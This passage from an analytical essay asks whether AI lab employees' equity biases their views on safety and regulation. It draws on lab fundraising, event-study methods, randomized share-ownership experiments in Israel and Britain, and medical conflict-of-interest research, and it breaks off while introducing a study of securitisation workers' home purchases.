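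The labs' leaders have continued to propose common limits. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and require each lab to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes their preferred measure, perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

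OpenAI was trying to raise money when its leaders made this proposal, so they presumably didn't expect it to frighten investors away. They may have thought that limits on all labs would cost shareholders little, or that rivals would never agree to them. A cap on the most capable models would hold back the leading lab and give the others time to catch up, so the leading lab's employees would have the most to lose.

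Anthropic's fundraising fits the same pattern. It confidentially filed its draft registration statement on 1 June 2026, a few weeks after raising money at a valuation of $965 billion. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes how, three days after the filing, the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, urged the world to keep open "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. In September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models. He argued that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it at all could leave it to authoritarian governments. That second concern limits any common slowdown, because a lab outside the agreement could win customers that the others had expected to keep.

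During September's public alarm about AI safety, Primack (2026), in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, reported that the company would still probably list before the end of the year. It did, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, counting shares not yet issued. Months of public calls for restraint, including from Anthropic's chief executive, didn't stop investors from paying over 50% more than they had in the spring. Perhaps they thought a slowdown shared by all labs would cost little, but it is at least as likely that they didn't expect one.

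### Rules that burden small rivals more

Some rules could make a large lab's shares more valuable. Suppose a new law requires every developer to spend $200 million a year on testing and reporting. At a 10% discount rate, paying that sum forever has a present value of $2 billion. This is less than 0.2% of the value of a company worth $1.2 trillion, and the company would break even if the law raised its future profits by the same fraction. A start-up worth $1 billion couldn't afford to comply, and some of its customers would go to the large lab.

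This is the core of the regulatory-capture argument, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own benefit. If the argument applies to AI, equity gives employees a reason to support regulation that benefits their lab. A lab's support for a bill is then weak evidence that its staff are putting safety before money. To judge their motives, one would have to know whether the cost of complying rises with a developer's size, and whether the lab also supports rules that would delay its own releases.

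American policy in 2026 doesn't fit the argument very well. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. Licensing is a standard way to keep out newcomers, but here the government restrained two of the largest companies.

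### Measuring the effect of a regulatory shock

Economists usually estimate how much a new rule costs shareholders with an event study. They pick the day investors learned the news, use earlier trading to work out how the share normally moves with the market, and subtract that expected movement from the actual one. Suppose a lab's shares usually move 1.5 times as far as the market, and on the day of a vote the market falls 2% and the shares fall 7%. The market accounts for 3 points of the fall. The other 4 points are the abnormal return, which economists attribute to the vote if no other important news came out that day.

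They also have to check that a 4% gap is unusual. If the share's daily movements have a standard deviation of 4% after removing the market's effect, a gap at least this large occurs on about one ordinary day in three. The vote would have to move the shares by about 8% to meet the usual standard of statistical significance, so a single-company study would probably miss the 5% loss from a common six-month delay.

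A study of how share prices react when a law passes can also understate the law's cost if investors expected it. If a law will cut a company's value by 10% and investors already think it 70% likely to pass, the price has fallen by 7% before the vote and falls only another 3% or so when the law passes. The study then finds less than a third of the real cost unless it also covers the days when the law became likely. Averaging over many companies or many laws reduces the noise, but there are only a few frontier labs, and the largest technology companies earn most of their money from other businesses.

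Anthropic's shares had traded for little more than two weeks by early December 2026, too short a time to establish how they normally move. The two regulatory shocks aimed at the company, a dispute over military use of its models and the June export-control order, came while it was still private. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow every lawful military use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case.

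A private company's share price is a poor guide to how much its value depends on speed or light regulation. Months may pass between agreed prices, and only investors who want to buy help set them. In a public market, people who think the price is too high can sell their shares or bet against the company. Investors in a funding round may also get rights that ordinary shares lack, such as being repaid first if the company fails.

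Investors valued Anthropic at $350 billion in early 2026, around the start of the Pentagon dispute, at $965 billion in the spring, and at about $1.5 trillion in November. These increases reflect sales growth, with third-quarter revenue at twelve times its level a year earlier. The Pentagon's designation came between the first two valuations and the export-control order between the last two. Either could have lowered the company's value by 5% or 10%, but the effect would not be detectable from valuations so far apart.

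Revenue is a little more informative about the June order. Anthropic's two best models were unavailable for the last 19 days of the second quarter, yet its revenue grew by 144% that quarter. Customers could presumably use its other models. The company seems able to survive a withdrawal of under three weeks, but that doesn't tell us much about an order lasting a year. Both shocks also fell mainly on Anthropic and left its rivals free to take its customers, so even a perfect measurement of their effects would overstate the cost of a rule that bound every lab equally.

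Alphabet's shares did trade throughout, but they are also hard to interpret. An order against Anthropic helps Alphabet's own AI business but lowers the value of its large stake in Anthropic. The two effects could cancel out, so a study might find no reaction in Alphabet's share price.

### Ordinary swings in the share price

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares fell from an opening price of $111.50 to about $97 in roughly the first half hour of trading. The Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3% that day. Subtracting the index's entire fall still leaves a drop of more than 10%, presumably because traders were working out what a newly listed company was worth. By the next day, Reuters reported the shares at $87.28, 22% below the opening price, while other technology shares were also falling. At 13.4 billion shares, Anthropic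 lost about $325 billion of market value in two days of trading, over four times what a 5% fall from the opening price would have removed.

The shares then recovered slightly. Anthropic's finance chief reported selling shares at about $90 and $92 on 27 November (Rao, 2026, *SEC Form 4*). At those prices, the company was worth roughly $1.2 trillion, about 6% or 7% less than at its first close.

Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, attributed the stock's weak start to investors' worries about debt and data-centre spending, and to a scandal that had led Nvidia's chief executive to resign the week before. The third cause Tangermann gave was that lawmakers who had campaigned against data centres were about to take control of Congress. Expected regulation may therefore explain some of the fall, but the price alone doesn't show how much.

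The cost of regulation still matters to a shareholder even when the share price swings widely. She can hope that good and bad luck will roughly cancel out over the years, and she can reduce her risk by selling some shares once the lock-up ends. A rule that lowers profits offers no matching chance of a gain. But she would struggle to detect a 5% loss from regulation in a share price that can move 10% in a day, so she has to judge that cost mostly from arguments, including those of colleagues who own the same shares.

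## Experiments on money and judgement

People who are less worried about AI may be more willing to join an AI company, so comparing employees' opinions with outsiders' wouldn't show whether owning shares had biased the employees. Experimenters avoid this problem by deciding at random who gets a financial stake. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, so a clear difference afterwards must come from the stake or from something that came with it.

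Experimenters cannot give people fortunes at random. In the experiments closest to the situation at AI labs, ordinary voters received $50 to $100 of shares for a few weeks. Other experiments assigned people a side to argue or offered them a commission, and examined how they interpreted the evidence.

### Knowing one's side before the facts

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues gave pairs of people the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas court case, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. One person played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both knew that they had identical material. Before negotiating, each wrote down what a fair settlement would be and guessed what the judge, who had seen the same papers, had awarded.

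The motorcyclists' figures were higher than the drivers'. But when people learned their side only after reading the testimony, the gap shrank and more pairs settled. Everyone knew their side by the time they wrote down their figures, so a simple wish to win should have affected those who learned it before reading and those who learned it after equally. The difference must have arisen during the reading, presumably because people who already had a side paid more attention to the testimony that helped it.

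In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy and colleagues found a similar effect of order in paid advice. Advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and could earn a commission on one of them. Those who learned about the commission before assessing the investments gave more biased advice than those who learned about it afterwards, even though both groups knew about it before making a recommendation.

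If this carries over to the labs, it matters whether a researcher studied the risks before or after learning about their equity. Carlsmith had studied AI risk for years before Anthropic offered him shares. A graduate hired in 2026 learns about her grant from the offer letter, before she has seen any of the company's internal safety evidence, so the same number of shares could bias her more. Carlsmith's advantage applies only to what he studied before the offer, because both of them will know what they own when they see the test results for a new model.

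Neither result proves that people believe their own biased judgements, since a negotiator might write down a convenient figure without believing it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this by comparing participants' public statements with their private judgements. Participants had a clear incentive to be objective in private, so their private judgements should have been unbiased if they had only been helping their side in public. Instead, the private judgements were biased in the same direction. Moore and colleagues concluded that the participants believed what they had said.

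That fits the motivated beliefs in Bénabou's model, and it suggests that rewarding accuracy doesn't eliminate them. It also gives some support to Thomas's view that colleagues matter more than equity, because the bias that Moore et al. found came from affiliation with an interested party, and employees without equity are still affiliated with their employer.

### Telling the listener about the stake

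Carlsmith and Thomas both told their readers that they held Anthropic equity. Such disclosure is meant to let readers adjust for bias, but experiments by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed that it can make advice worse. An adviser who has disclosed a conflict of interest may feel free to exaggerate because she has warned the listener. She may also exaggerate because she expects the listener to discount her advice. The listener knows the likely direction of her bias but has to guess its size.

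Suppose an employee who owns shares in her company privately thinks there is a 10% chance that a model will cause serious harm. If she doesn't disclose the shares and tells a legislator 8%, he believes her and is off by two percentage points. If she discloses them and says 4%, he might raise her estimate by half to correct for bias. He would then be at 6%, four points below her real view, even though he corrected in the right direction.

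In some later experiments, disclosure did not make advice worse. In the example, it makes advice worse only because the employee changes her estimate by more than the legislator corrects for. An employee who had already published her estimate, or who expected other experts to check it, would be less able to change it. Disclosure also can't remove a bias that the employee doesn't know she has, because she can't report what she would have thought without her shares.

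### Shares before an Israeli election

Shares may also change the political views of people who give no advice and have almost no influence. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2018) tested this with 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters in the weeks before the March 2015 election. They randomly assigned 309 people to a control group and offered the other 1,036 either shares or vouchers for buying shares, worth about $50 or $100. The smaller amount was roughly two-thirds of an average day's wage.

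Most of the shares tracked a bank, a telecoms company or a stock index, either in Israel or in the Palestinian territories. Each week the participants heard how their asset had done and could trade up to a tenth of their holdings. Anyone who did not enter a decision lost that tenth, which gave them a reason to keep paying attention. The experiment lasted up to seven weeks.

Israeli politics was divided mainly over the conflict with the Palestinians. The left wanted to restart peace talks, and the right thought concessions were too dangerous. Moves towards peace tend to raise both Israeli and Palestinian share prices, so the participants had a small financial reason to vote for the left.

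Jha and Shayo asked the political questions in separate, anonymous surveys so that people wouldn't give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. This seems to have worked. Of the 840 people who had taken up the offer, only one mentioned the election when asked what researchers could learn from the investment study.

In the control group, 24.8% voted for the left and 35.8% for the right. Among those offered shares, 30.9% voted for the left and 31.2% for the right. After adjusting for earlier votes and personal characteristics, Jha and Shayo estimate that the offer raised the left's vote share by about 6 percentage points and lowered the right's by about 4. The second estimate is less certain, with a p-value of 0.066. Both estimates cover everyone offered shares, including the roughly one-fifth who never took part. For those who did take part, the estimates are 7.3 and 5.4 points.

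The details of the experiment don't support self-interest as the explanation for the shift in votes. Jha and Shayo had cashed out about a third of the shareholders, chosen at random, the weekend before the vote. Those people no longer gained from a rise in share prices, yet their votes shifted at least as far as those of people who still held shares. The table shows the shift on a scale where a vote for the right counts as 0, the centre as 0.5 and the left as 1.

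| Holdings on election day | Share price had risen | Share price had fallen |
|---|---|---|
| Already cashed out | 0.067 | 0.084 |
| Still held | 0.055 | 0.005 |

The only group that barely changed was the one still holding shares that had lost value. Jha and Shayo suggest that people become more cautious once a loss is final, but more willing to gamble while it is only on paper. They call this part of their analysis exploratory, and the groups are small enough that the pattern could be partly due to chance. Still, there is no sign that owning shares on the day of the vote had any additional effect.

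The size of the stake made little difference either. People assigned $50 moved by 0.044 on the same scale, and people assigned $100 moved by 0.016 more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If they had been voting to increase the value of their portfolios, doubling the stake should have had a larger effect.

The shareholders' view of the conflict did change. They became more willing to accept specific concessions, such as dividing Jerusalem, and expected a peace agreement to do more for Israel's economy. They were no more likely than the control group to expect to gain personally. Their changed expectations for the economy explain only about 16% of the change in votes, so much of the mechanism remains unknown. Jha and Shayo think that following the market made people more aware of what the conflict was costing the country. The effect on voting intentions was still there a year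 later.

The Israeli shareholders therefore kept their new views after they no longer held the shares. If lab equity has the same effect, an Anthropic employee who sells all her equity after the lock-up may keep opinions she formed while she held it.

Jha, Shayo and Weiss (2025), in *Financial market exposure increases generalized trust*, used the same experiment and found that the offer of shares also raised the proportion who said that most people can be trusted, by about 6 percentage points from 23.8% in the control group. They had expected this only where the shares did well, but trust rose even among people whose shares fell. They attribute this to investors getting used to relying on strangers who have a reason to serve their interests. An employee might come to trust her company's managers in the same way, although the survey question was about people in general.

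### Shares before the Brexit referendum

Shayo, Jha and the political scientist Yotam Margalit ran a second experiment in England in 2016, in the weeks around the referendum on leaving the European Union. According to *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, a VoxEU summary by Margalit and Shayo, it involved about 2,700 adults, 60% of whom had never invested in shares. The researchers gave 1,560 of them £50 each to invest over six weeks.

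Some participants traded shares in real companies such as Apple, Rolls-Royce and Siemens. Others traded assets tied to the results of American baseball teams, which offered the same excitement and risk without involving the stock market. Another group traded company shares with pretend money. As in Israel, the political questions came in what looked like an unrelated survey. *How do Markets Shape Preferences?* (Margalit and Shayo, 2017) describes a different-looking interface with no mention of the investment study.

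Investing moved people to the right on economic questions, such as whether the government should reduce inequality and how far success depends on luck. Averaged over all the groups that traded, the shift was 9–12% of the distance between Labour and Conservative voters. Among those who traded company shares with real money, it was 11–14%. The baseball group moved less, and its shift could be due to chance. The pretend-money group showed no detectable change. Most of the overall effect remained a year later.

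The real-money shareholders also moved to the right on market regulation and taxation. Support for letting people invest their national insurance savings in the stock market rose by about 7.5 percentage points, from a base of roughly 24%. Their views on unemployment benefits didn't change. Their investment returns seemed to make little difference, but they had become more confident that ordinary people could invest successfully.

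Of the experiments, this one comes closest to testing the suspicion that shareholders will oppose regulation. Holding £50 of shares in companies they had no part in running made participants somewhat less keen on regulating markets. But the questions were about the economy in general. A lab employee who becomes more favourable to markets may still want strict rules for AI, particularly if she thinks AI could kill her.

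The result was different for votes in the referendum itself. *Resisting Populism through Financial Market Exposure* (Jha, 2026) analysed 2,333 participants from the same experiment, 431 of them in the control group. Being offered assets to trade raised the share who voted to remain in the EU by 2.5 to 3.1 percentage points. In the control group, 17.2% said that the EU meant economic prosperity to them, and people who had traded were 4.5 points more likely to say so.

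The evidence for the change in votes is fairly weak. Jha's p-values, between 0.034 and 0.059, come from one-sided tests, which only look for an increase. The usual two-sided test, which allows for a change in either direction, would give p-values about twice as large, and none would be significant at the 5% level. Jha also hadn't registered the analysis in advance, although the ethics application of May 2016 shows that studying attitudes to European integration was a purpose of the study from the start. Among people who had been undecided before the vote, the estimated effect was about 15 to 17 points, but the control group probably included only around 50 of them.

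Jha's most useful comparison for testing self-interest is between people whose payments rose when shares in Rolls-Royce, Vodafone and the drinks company Diageo fell and people who gained when the same shares rose. If participants were voting for their own profit, the two groups should have voted differently. Jha reports that neither the stakes nor the direction of prices explains the effect on the vote.

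Margalit and Shayo's result seems to conflict with this, because they found a shift in economic values only when real money was involved, not pretend money. Real money may have mattered mainly because it got people to pay attention. In Jha's sample, 61% of those offered a pretend portfolio took it up, compared with 81% of those offered real shares in the same British companies. The pretend-money group also had only 260 people, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

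The type of asset people owned also seems to have mattered. Jha found that owning shares in companies that illustrated Britain's trade with Europe, such as Volkswagen, affected the vote more than owning American assets. In Israel, though, Israeli and Palestinian shares had similar effects. Two experiments are too few to show which pattern is more typical, and Shayo and Jha worked on both.

### From $100 to $44 million

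A shareholder in the Israeli experiment had almost no selfish reason to change her vote. Jha and Shayo estimate that when polls predicted a 1% rise in the right's share of the vote, the Israeli stocks in the study fell by about 1.6%. A shareholder with $100 of these stocks would lose $1.60. But she was one of 5.9 million eligible voters, so she could expect a vote for the left to save her less than a hundredth of a cent.

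The release evaluator in the earlier example expects to lose $440,000 by arguing for a delay, which is more than ten billion times as much. Self-interest could hardly have affected votes in the experiment, so the results can't show that it wouldn't affect her judgement. Jha and Shayo say that larger holdings would probably affect people's votes directly.

The experiments are better evidence about engineers with little influence, whose shares would have to affect speed and safety mostly through their beliefs or their colleagues. Randomly assigned shares changed the beliefs of people who had practically nothing to gain. Since $100 had hardly more effect than $50, the effect on beliefs may not grow much with the size of the holding. Owning $10 million in shares may change an employee's beliefs no more than owning $10,000 would, although her direct financial interest is a thousand times larger.

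AI researchers might respond less than the participants did, because they have less to learn. In both experiments most people had no recent experience of the stock market, and in the Israeli one the estimated effect was somewhat larger among these beginners. Following a telecoms share for seven weeks may well teach a beginner something about the national economy, but a researcher who has worked on language models for years probably learns little about AI from owning part of a lab. This argument doesn't apply to the bias in reading evidence, since Babcock and colleagues' negotiators had all the facts and still disagreed.

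Holding shares for longer could strengthen or weaken the effect. Lab employees hold theirs for years, and many presumably check the price every day, so they get far more exposure to whatever changed the participants' minds. They also have years to notice that they might be biased and to hear from people who disagree with them. The experiments suggest that the change can happen quickly. In Israel it appeared after four weeks, less time than Anthropic's staff will have spent under the lock-up by Christmas.

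## Financial ties in medicine and science

The participants in the share experiments owned $50 to $100 of stock, and most had no expertise to put at risk. In medicine, some experts have taken money for years from the companies whose products they assess. But those ties were not randomly assigned, so researchers who have them may also differ from other researchers in other ways.

In the mid-1990s, doctors disagreed about the safety of calcium-channel antagonists, a class of drugs for high blood pressure. In *Conflict of Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists*, Stelfox and colleagues (1998) collected articles on the dispute from March 1995 to September 1996, classed each as supportive, neutral or critical of the drugs, and asked the authors about their finances. Among supportive authors, 96% had a financial relationship with a company that made the drugs, compared with 60%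 of neutral authors and 37% of critical authors.

Stelfox also asked about ties to makers of rival treatments, such as beta-blockers. Every supportive author had a tie to some drug company, compared with 67% of neutral authors and 43% of critics. The ethicist Arthur Schafer, writing for CAUT, the Canadian university teachers' association, adds that even authors with ties to rival manufacturers were less critical than authors with no ties. Money from a rival should, if anything, have made them harsher on calcium-channel drugs, so the pattern looks more like general sympathy with the industry than a calculation about one product.

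Schafer also points out the study's main weakness, which is that Stelfox couldn't tell whether companies paid authors who then wrote favourably, or read favourable articles and then hired their authors.

### Research funding and personal fees

Much of the industry's money goes to universities and hospitals as research funding. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review for the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often as the others and drew favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate in quality for results and low for conclusions.

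Sponsored studies were at least as rigorous as independent ones on the usual measures, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often, so some of the bias seems to enter when people write up the findings.

Consulting fees and shares make a scientist richer, unlike research funding, which advances her career. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues, 2017) examines personal ties in a random sample of 195 drug trials published in 2013. The researchers read the declarations of each trial's first and last authors, then searched online for undeclared ties. They found ties for 34 of the 186 investigators who had declared none.

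Results were positive in 103 of 132 trials (78%) where a lead investigator had a tie to the drug's manufacturer and in 33 of 63 (52%) where none did, an odds ratio of 3.2. Trials by people with ties also tend to have industry funding, and *The ties that bind*, an editorial in the medical journal *BMJ*, gives this overlap as one reason earlier studies had disagreed. When Ahn and colleagues adjusted for funding, the odds ratio rose to 3.6. It was 3.4 after they adjusted for sample size, specialty, type of comparison and several other features. Personal ties therefore don't seem to be just a sign of who paid for the trial, although a comparison at one point in time can't show that they caused the results.

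All these odds ratios are far below the 40 in the calcium-channel dispute, probably in part because Stelfox chose an unusually heated argument. Someone judging a disputed danger also has more freedom to reach the answer they prefer than researchers who have to report a trial's numbers in some form.

### Share ownership

Very little of this evidence is about stock ownership. Of the 397 investigators in Ahn's sample, 39% received consulting or advisory payments and 20% received speakers' fees, but only 10% owned stock. Ahn and colleagues did not estimate the effect of owning stock separately.

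*Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) examined 509 trials from three leading medical journals and recorded which financial ties any author had declared. The adjusted figures in the table account for the other ties and for who funded the trial.

| Tie declared by any author | Trials | Favourable | Odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio |
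|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock in the funding company | 81 | 75% | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Employment by the funding company | 126 | 65% | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Grants | 182 | 57% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Personal fees | 200 | 55% | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Stock ownership was the only tie that still had a statistically significant association after adjustment. A difference also appears in the counts for the 148 trials funded only by companies, half of which had a shareholder among the authors. At least 54 of the 74 trials with a shareholder were favourable, compared with at most 39 of the 74 without one, a gap of at least 20 percentage points.

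The result is nonetheless fragile. Employment, fees and stock tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate statistically, and Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado advise caution. Shareholding authors may also be more common on a company's large late-stage trials, which go ahead only if a drug has already done well in smaller ones. An earlier study of major cardiovascular trials found no link with stock ownership, possibly because authors were then declaring fewer of their ties. Nobody recorded how much stock the authors held, so the study can't show whether $10 million biases people more than $10,000.

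Company employees most resemble AI lab staff, since they have a salary, colleagues and often shares at stake. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with an industry employee among the authors and 79% of trials without one. Both figures may be high because trials presumably attract more citations when a treatment works.

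### The same drugs with different funders

A sensible company pays for trials of drugs it expects to work, so its trials would succeed more often even if everyone involved were impartial. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials that tested the same drugs but had different funders. The drug company Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with a competitor's drug, Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding.

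In another of Oostrom's comparisons, 47% of patients on the antidepressant paroxetine improved in trials with the manufacturer's involvement, compared with 31% on a placebo, a gap of 16 points. In trials without it, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points. The sponsorship effect is the difference between the gaps, 14 points. Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug's measured advantage was 49% larger when its own manufacturer was involved.

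Oostrom also confirmed that companies fund more effective drugs and test them against weaker competitors, so a raw comparison of sponsored and independent trials mixes the effects of this selection with any bias. The 49% figure excludes those effects.

Most of that remainder seems to come from which trials companies publish. Schafer gives an example in which researchers run 20 trials of a drug, six come out positive and 14 negative, and 12 of the negative ones are never published. Doctors then read six positive results and two negative ones, although every researcher may have judged her own trial fairly. Oostrom estimated how many trials were missing and added them back, using the unpublished trials she had as a guide. The sponsorship effect fell by about half under one assumption and by about 90% under another. She calls this a back-of-the-envelope exercise. Differences in dosage, trial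 length and patients explained almost none of the effect, though that estimate is imprecise.

The effect also shrank after 2005, when leading journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance. Other rules and practices were changing at the same time, so registration may not account for the whole decline.

If AI labs resemble drug companies in this respect, the people who decide which safety results to release matter more than the people who run the tests. A lab could give the public an overly optimistic view of safety even if none of its evaluators were biased.

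Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, pooled research on 2,725 trials from 264 meta-analyses, each combining trials of similar treatments. Overall, commercial funding made no statistically significant difference to the reported benefit. But trials exaggerated the benefit by 12% on average when the funder was likely to have influenced the design, conduct, analysis or reporting. Nejstgaard and colleagues want the findings confirmed because they differ from earlier ones. They could fit with the Cochrane review if sponsors get more favourable results partly by choosing questions likely to produce them.

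### Doctors before and after a payment

Sales representatives visit the doctors who already prescribe the most, so paid doctors would prescribe more than unpaid ones even if the payments did nothing. The better studies follow the same doctor over time. *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (Carey, Lieber and Miller, 2020) linked an American register of company payments to the prescriptions of older and disabled patients with public insurance. Before the payment, prescribing by paid and unpaid doctors followed similar trends. In the six months after the payment, the number of a paid doctor's patients on the promoted drug rose by 2.2%, and spending on the drug rose by 5.2%.

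The median payment was about $10, usually in the form of a meal, and the results were similar when the study included only small payments. As in the Israeli experiment, the size of the sum doesn't seem to have mattered. A doctor who has already eaten the lunch gains nothing from prescribing the drug, so goodwill or a change of opinion must explain the increase. The visit also includes a sales talk, and the study can't separate gratitude for the food from persuasion by the talk.

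Carey, Daly and Li (2024), in *Nothing for Something*, ran a similar analysis for cancer drugs. Spending on the promoted drug rose by 4% in the year after a payment. The rise began in the month of the payment and had faded by the end of the year. Patients did not live longer, as they should have if the representatives had been teaching doctors to choose better drugs. The estimates rule out a fall in one-year mortality of more than about 0.74 percentage points, and doctors had also begun treating patients who were already less likely to die.

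Larger payments may have larger effects. Agha and Zeltzer (2022), in *Drug Diffusion through Peer Networks*, studied payments to doctors by companies marketing drugs that prevent blood clots. The companies spent mostly on large compensation payments to a small number of doctors. Over three years, payments raised prescriptions of the marketed drugs by 23%, including prescriptions to patients whose condition made the drug inadvisable. A quarter of the increase came through the paid doctors' peers. This is some of the best field evidence for a point Drake Thomas made about Anthropic, that both colleagues and money influence judgement, although here the colleagues' influence began with a payment.

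Ownership gives a doctor a more direct incentive. If she owns a tenth of a scanning centre that makes $500 on each scan, every patient she sends there earns her $50. US federal law has restricted such referrals for publicly insured patients since the early 1990s. American studies have generally found that owners order more scans and tests than other doctors. Selection is a problem here too, because doctors who already order many scans have the most to gain from buying into a scanner. Comparing the same doctors before and after they invest is again the convincing test.

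The doctor in this example decides on the referral herself and is certain to get her $50, so the lab staff most like her are executives and release evaluators.

Medicare, the American public insurance program, created a milder incentive of this kind for cancer drugs that doctors administer themselves. It paid them 104.3% of a drug's average price, so a doctor who bought at that average made $430 on a $10,000 drug and $43 on a $1,000 one. But company payments had about the same effect on these drugs as on ordinary prescriptions, from which doctors make no such profit. The margin may have affected which drugs doctors chose, but it doesn't seem to have made them more responsive to company payments.

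### The case that the concern is exaggerated

Defenders of industry ties point out that companies look for the people who know most, so excluding everyone with a tie would leave many decisions to less expert people. They also say that contact with companies spreads knowledge of new drugs and corrects under-prescribing. The first study by Carey and her co-authors gives them some support. Doctors who had received payments moved their patients to cheap generic versions as quickly as other doctors did, and the average quality of the drugs they prescribed didn't fall. On that evidence, the payments cost insurers money but didn't clearly harm patients.

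Some studies find no association. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of 178 trials in hand surgery, found no relationship between authors' conflicts and results that favoured the funder. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* likewise found no association with the size of effects in cardiovascular trials, but only 12% of its trials lacked industry funding, so it could easily have missed a difference. A representative of the British drug industry's trade body told The Pharmaceutical Journal that Ahn's findings may not apply in the United Kingdom, where money for trials goes to organisations instead of individuals. This is a reasonable objection for fees, but it is less relevant to shares, which belong to individuals everywhere.

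The sceptics' case is well supported for trial results. When researchers compare similar trials, much of the gap comes from which drugs companies test and which results they publish, and neither requires investigators to be dishonest. Their case is weaker for the prescribing studies, because selection can't easily explain a change that begins in the same month as the payment. Some investigators are also dishonest. Ahn and colleagues cite a 2002 survey of 3,247 American government-funded scientists in which 15.5% admitted changing a study's design, methods or results under pressure from a funder.

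Part of the disagreement is about what "conflict of interest" means. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, treats a conflict of interest as a situation that creates a risk of undue influence, and adds that the term doesn't imply wrongdoing. The claim that most researchers with financial ties are honest may therefore be true without contradicting the guideline.

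### What can expose a biased judgement

Medicine can catch some of its mistakes. In 2000 a leading journal published a trial in which the arthritis drug Celebrex appeared to cause fewer ulcers than two older drugs. All 16 authors were employees or paid consultants of the drug's manufacturer. The article covered six months of data from a year-long trial, and as Schafer recounts, the full year's data didn't support the claim. An advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that Celebrex had no proven safety advantage.

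Some judgements at AI labs can be checked in the same way. If a lab reports that a model can't help with a cyberattack, outsiders with access to the model can repeat the test. If developers and independent groups both tested enough of the same models, researchers could make a comparison like Oostrom's.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are much harder to check. Suppose a shareholder puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next five years at 2%, and a critic without shares puts it at 10%. If five years pass without one, someone who began by thinking the two equally credible should favour the shareholder by only 52% to 48%, because that outcome was 98% likely on the shareholder's forecast and 90% likely on the critic's. Neither forecaster would have much reason to change her mind, and nobody could tell whether owning shares had biased the shareholder's estimate.

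A lab researcher writing about catastrophic risk is more like the writers in the calcium-channel dispute than like an investigator running a trial, because the researcher is also arguing about a danger that the evidence hasn't yet settled. The link between financial ties and opinions was closest in that dispute, but Stelfox couldn't tell whether the money or the opinion came first.

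## Financial ties in banking and company management

Economists can compare what people in finance sell to customers with how those people invest their own savings and what houses they buy. A medical researcher who defends a drug in print may never have to take it, so outsiders have little to go on except what she writes. A banker who avoids for herself what she sells to others is probably being dishonest, while one who buys it too probably believes in it, though she may believe in it because she profits from selling it.

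### Bankers' own houses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks securitised home loans, bundling them into bonds that they sold to investors. Average house prices in 20 large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. In e-mails that later emerged in lawsuits, people in the business called such products garbage. But in August 2007 Joseph Cassano, of the insurer AIG's financial products arm, told investors he could hardly imagine losing a single dollar on its mortgage-linked contracts. These statements don't show what most people in the business expected house prices to do.

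In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) compared the home purchases and sales of 400 people who worked in securitisation with those of 400 share analysts who didn't cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't practise property law. They chose the securitisation group from mid-level managers, such as vice presidents and managing directors, on the registration list for the industry's largest conference in early 2006. The analysts worked at similar firms and also earned well in the boom, which matters because people with large bonuses may buy houses whatever they expect prices to do.

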